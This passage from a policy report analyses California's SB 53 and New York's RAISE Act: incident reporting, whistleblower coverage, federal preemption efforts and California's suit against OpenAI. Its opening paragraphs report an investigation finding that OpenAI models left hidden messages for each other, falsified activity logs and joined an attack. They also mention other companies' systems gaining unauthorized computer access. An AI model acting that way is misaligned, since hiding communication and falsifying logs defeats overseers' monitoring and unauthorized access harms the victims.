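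Evidence that emerged after Snow spoke strengthens the case for a report. In late August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the models had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Falsifying logs looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring. The remaining question is whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. That depends on how officials interpret that phrase, which no court appears to have done. The office has not changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable.

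The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. The METR and Redwood investigation was far more informative, but OpenAI limited its scope. The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would not have helped, since they were not due to start until 2030.

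Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents in which their own systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. There is no public count of the reports the Office of Emergency Services has received, and its first anonymized summary is not due until January 1, 2027.

California has instead pursued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 15, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

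The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. The older laws also let the state ask a judge to order changes at the company. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason Bonta did not cite it in the caption.

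The hack changed some positions on the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026). Constantin says the company had opposed the law, which is hard to reconcile with its mild approval at the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that around the same time, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

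The legislature does not appear to have changed the incident rules since. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve. The report also treated basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

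### New York's preparations

New York has begun hiring enforcement staff before its law takes effect. The new office in the Department of Financial Services made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The amended act lets the office add only reporting and publication duties, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need a new law.

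The office opened its registration portal on November 10, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's job more broadly, as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy from AI harms in general. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

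### Federal attempts to override the laws

No federal measure appears to have overridden or suspended either law. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill, President Trump asked Congress that November to attach a new one to the annual defense bill. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz argued that a single national standard would help the country compete with China, while Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general also wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the defense bill without the moratorium.

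Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Lau and colleagues, it directs federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding grants, including broadband funding, from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to win in court, persuade Congress to act, or pressure a state into backing down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the federal government does not seem to have sued over either that law or SB 53. The order may have strengthened the case for matching California's text, but as far as the reporting shows, nobody involved in the negotiations has said so publicly.

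The most direct threat since then is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to the June roundup by Lau and colleagues, the draft would impose a three-year block on state laws about AI model development, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to federal regulators and undergo independent audits twice a year.

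The federal draft is in some ways stricter than the state laws it would displace. It would require audits, which neither state does, and would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost a company $30 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The draft would leave states free to regulate how people use AI and to enforce general laws such as consumer protection. California's suit against OpenAI rests on such laws, so it might survive even if SB 53 did not.

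In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by proposing mandatory outside testing and government power to block high-risk deployments, Lau and colleagues reported. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act as amended lets a state block a release.

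## How did contributors judge the laws?

The contributors who judged SB 53 thought it useful but too weak. Mehta Stein and Harris wanted AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, and Luskin wanted the law to protect more whistleblowers. Butler and Sylvain defended states' right to regulate AI without naming SB 53 or the RAISE Act. No contributor seems to have judged the RAISE Act.

### Liability for harm

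Mehta Stein and Harris argued in June 2025 that the public needs to be able to sue AI companies for injuries, just as people injured by a product can usually sue its maker. They said Newsom's working group had avoided the subject, with no substantive discussion of liability in its final report. Because of that omission and the report's release more than halfway through the legislative year, they expected liability bills to stall until at least 2026. They also feared that legislators would expect Newsom to veto any later liability bill, because he had endorsed a report that left liability out.

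They compared commissioning the report to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They thought there was already enough evidence to act on, such as scams aimed at the elderly, nude deepfakes and discriminatory software. If the legislature did nothing, Californians could try a ballot measure, as they had for privacy, or wait for the courts, which might take a decade or more.

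The argument is weakest where it connects these harms to the veto. SB 1047's liability applied only to disasters, so it would not have helped a pensioner who lost $20,000 to a cloned voice. Ordinary negligence and consumer protection law can already apply to AI companies, which is why court cases are pending. SB 53 leaves victims' rights under those laws alone but gives them no new claim, since only the attorney general can seek its fines. The prediction of a stall was partly wrong, because that October Newsom signed AB 316, which addresses the defense that an AI acted autonomously.

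Mehta Stein and Harris supported SB 53 and wished that the year's AI bills "went even further". At the time, the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, so they were not judging the disclosure rules. Those rules were in the bill by July, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations.

The best reply to them is that disclosure should come first because legislators don't yet know which rules would work. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish good practices. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, so this is partly a defense of Singer's own work, but others support the view. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also describes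 a path from structured transparency to a base of evidence. The free-market Reason Foundation, which might have opposed any such law, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that timely disclosures give the state the data to deal with risks as they emerge.

Disclosure could also help people who sue AI companies. A victim who claims negligence has to show that the company did not take reasonable care, and published frameworks are evidence of which precautions the company and its competitors thought necessary. The most revealing documents will be harder to get, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from California's public records law.

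The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out a more basic problem, that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one. It quotes the working group's own warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which used the tobacco industry as an example. It also quotes Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Starting with disclosure is reasonable if legislators later act on what they learn. SB 53 provides for this only for the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change those definitions, but no one has a similar duty to reconsider liability.

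### Whom the whistleblower section protects

Luskin credits SB 53 with making developers inform workers of their rights and with requiring a secure way to raise concerns. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief their directors every quarter. Luskin objects to the law's rules on who can use the protections, how much harm must be at stake, and what an employee can win in court.

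The objection about coverage is mostly right. The new section protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and many ordinary staff. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, officer or board member, and San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing to amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025. Harris had warned a US Senate hearing a year earlier that lobbyists could make well-meant wording "meaningless" at the last minute.

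Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended its limits on who qualifies for protection. Gandhi told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify, more of them will use the protections unfairly, and companies could lose trade secrets. But the section protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not leaks to the press or competitors. Covering more employees would therefore have exposed fewer secrets than Gandhi suggested.

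It isn't clear who counts as a "covered employee", a question the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, examines in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. On a narrow reading, only staff who work on catastrophic risk would qualify. A broad reading would also include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

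Luskin underrates the protection that other employees already have. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, printed in the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not limit this law, including for employees who are not "covered employees." Luskin calls the clause unclear and takes it as an admission that many potential whistleblowers lack coverage. LawAI reads it as protecting any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, which fits the wording better. Employees left out of SB 53's own whistleblower section are therefore protected if they report that a developer has broken its commitments under the act, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

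### How much harm, and how much proof

Luskin lists three kinds of critical safety incident, all involving harm that has already happened, and objects that a concern shouldn't need such "dramatic occurrences" to be worth reporting. The enacted California law has a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, and nobody need be hurt. More importantly, the list defines which employees are covered, not what they may report. A covered employee may report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or any violation of the act's duties for developers.

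SB 53 protects employees who report a danger before it hurts anyone. A table in San Francisco Public Press wrongly marks the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. Wiener told the outlet that protection would apply "before or after", as the statute provides.

A serious remaining objection is that the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so an employee has to judge whether a single incident could reach the law's threshold for casualties or damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Catastrophic risks are hard to estimate, and employees who can't tell how large a disaster would be may stay silent.

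Luskin overstates the proof that a whistleblower needs. An employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists, which requires some factual basis but much less than proof. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, and section 1102.5 uses it too. But LawAI also found that SB 53 could mislead whistleblowers, because it opens the internal channel to anyone covered who reports in good faith while protecting only those with reasonable cause from retaliation. A safety researcher could properly report an honest hunch through the channel, lose anonymity, be fired, and have no claim under the new section.

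### What a whistleblower can win

The new section mentions attorney's fees and court orders against retaliation, and those orders stay in force during an appeal. As Luskin says, it doesn't explicitly list damages or back pay. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads it as allowing damages, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), and LawAI expects the Labor Code's usual remedies to apply. They are probably right, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career would want the section to list those remedies.

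Luskin does not mention the section's rule on the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule may help employees more than any listed remedy, because employers usually hold the records that explain a dismissal.

The official penalties for retaliation are weak. SB 53's fines don't apply to it, and the penalty under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum. A lawsuit for damages would be a bigger deterrent.

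Luskin prefers the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025. By Luskin's account, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It would also spell out full remedies and void agreements that force disputes into private arbitration. These terms would fill the main gaps in SB 53, but the bill had not become law when Luskin wrote. SB 53 could still protect some workers while Congress considered it.

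### An engineer who reports a false statement

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model and states in its transparency report that outside evaluators tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer who maintains the testing computers but has no safety duties sees in the login records that the evaluators never used those computers. The engineer sends the records to California's attorney general. A month later, the company fires the engineer.

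The engineer is probably not a covered employee, so the new whistleblower section doesn't protect them. But SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of any state law. Even if the statement turned out to be true because the evaluators had worked on another system, the engineer would still be protected as long as the suspicion was reasonable.

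The law presumes the firing was retaliation unless the company can show otherwise, because the firing came within 90 days of the report (Rosenthal, 2023, *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims*). An engineer who won could collect damages and attorney's fees (Seyfarth, 2025, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*), as well as the penalty of up to $10,000.

The engineer would still have to be careful. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, so attaching the model's code to the complaint could give the company a lawful reason to act. The section also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may report to.

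If the company has told the truth and followed its framework, it has broken no law, so section 1102.5 does not apply even if the engineer has good reason to think the model could help a terrorist release a deadly virus. The engineer would have no protection for reporting that danger, although a colleague on the safety team would.

| Who reports | A breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, no law broken | A smaller danger, no law broken |
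|---|---|---|---|
| Employee on the safety team | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Employee with no safety duties | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Independent contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The table covers only SB 53 and section 1102.5. Luskin notes that California courts also let employees sue over firings that violate public policy, which could help in some of the other cases. Section 1102.5 may also cover some agency workers, because it treats certain client companies as employers.

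### The executive order against state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 led Tech Policy Press contributors to ask whether states could keep such laws at all. In *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, Sylvain (2025) argued that the order would probably fail. An executive order instructs federal officials and does not bind the public. Those officials have only the powers Congress gives them, and Congress has passed no law that comes close to overriding state rules on AI.

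Sylvain's main precedent is Gonzales v. Oregon. Oregon had allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to people with incurable diseases, and the Justice Department declared that this was not a legitimate medical use. The Supreme Court ruled against the department, partly because Congress had not clearly authorized it to make that decision. Sylvain expects a challenge to state AI laws to fail for the same reason.

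Another argument against the laws is that the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states. Sylvain concedes that "there is something to" this argument but replies that companies can now use location technology to offer different services in different states. That reply works for a chatbot feature but not for SB 53, since a developer can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for California. A better reply is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information, which costs little compared with training the model.

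Bullock (2025) gives another answer in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary on the leaked draft. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that such state laws are generally valid unless they deliberately favor local businesses. Andreessen Horowitz relies on an older test that weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits, and argues that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislators.

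Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argues that states should keep legislating. Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, says that states have led on privacy and online safety while Congress did little, and that there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with state laws. Butler also argues that regulators of a complex technology should start small and learn from the results, whereas Trump and Cruz wanted to stop the states before proposing anything to replace their laws.

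Butler goes too far in writing that the federal government has no standing to challenge existing state laws. The government has sued states directly before, including Arizona over its immigration law in 2010. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, is more careful, saying that the government would have to base its suit on a federal statute or the Constitution because Trump's AI executive order alone gives it no right to sue. The center thinks virtually all state AI laws are probably legally sound. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) also described the order as unlikely to succeed.

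But the order could discourage state laws even if courts ruled against it. Bullock thought the threat to withhold federal grants was the part most likely to affect state legislation. An estimated $21 billion or more in broadband money was at risk nationwide, and a state might drop a bill to avoid years of delay, even if it expected to win eventually. California and New York can resist this pressure better than small rural states because they are richer. Butler doubted that the Commerce Department could lawfully withhold the money, but said little about states that give in before a court rules.

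Neither Butler nor Sylvain discusses the part of the order most relevant to SB 53. That part tells officials to look for state laws that force AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. SB 53 depends on compulsory disclosure, so a company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak.

### Hendrix's coverage

That passage of the order appears in Hendrix's news report, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). Hendrix describes each agency's task and notes what had changed since the draft, including new exceptions for child safety laws. Hendrix quotes Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, at some length, but calls the claim that states had introduced over 1,000 AI bills "disputed" and refers to the planned list of onerous laws as a "hit list". Both outside reactions quoted in the report come from critics, although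 Hendrix says that technology firms supported the order.

The report omits SB 53, which would have been worth mentioning. Hendrix quotes Trump's complaint at the signing that developers might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states", but doesn't say that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act as passed required any approval. Two days later Hendrix interviewed Sylvain for the podcast *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), whose title suggests that the conversation was critical of the order.

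Hendrix's reporting on the moratorium was more balanced. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, gives a full quotation each to an opponent and a supporter, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the idea. Hendrix's report on the moratorium's defeat, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), stresses the broad opposition from unions, religious groups and state attorneys general of both parties. None of these news reports gives Hendrix's opinion of the two state laws.

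### The case for one national standard

Thierer told Congress that costly and contradictory state rules would destroy small AI companies and a moratorium would let a national market develop. In Lima-Strong's explainer, McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said of SB 53 that the federal government should lead "in governing the national AI market". Michigan Public (2025) reported that Trump said the country had to be unified because China was.

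One good argument here doesn't depend on China. If California's rules in effect become national policy, people in other states have to live with decisions by legislators they can't vote out. California accepts part of this reasoning. SB 53 overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a Californian city or county adopted from 2025 on. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, so that companies needn't follow two sets of requirements.

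But California replaced local rules with a state law, while the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, gave this as her reason for helping to remove it from the budget bill. She said in a statement that Hendrix quoted that until Congress had passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

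The complaint about contradictory rules is also weaker now that California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, because a company that prepares for one has done most of the work for the others. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

The House discussion draft of June 2026 is a stronger proposal than the moratorium because it combines a three-year block on state laws with national duties for large developers, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the draft did too little.

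Americans for Responsible Innovation is wary of simply turning SB 53 into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated definition, but Congress may take years to do so even when everyone agrees. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which models, developers and incidents it covers. A three-year limit on preemption would reduce the danger of an outdated federal law, since states could act again after three years.

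### Whether the laws go too far

McCune's criticism of SB 53, which Lima-Strong quoted in a news article, is the closest Tech Policy Press came to an argument that the law was too strict. The site has no similar argument about the RAISE Act, but Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the text passed in June 2025 gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk" and left legislators little say as safety standards changed.

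Courts regularly apply the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases, and a judge could have rejected the attorney general's view of it. But companies would have had to decide whether to release a model before any court had explained what the word meant for frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation favored this ban on unreasonably risky releases because it would have given the state some recourse against a company with poor safeguards. The amendment removed the ban, which ended most of this dispute. The worry about executive power still partly applies to the final text, because New York's new office can add disclosure rules without a vote of the legislature.
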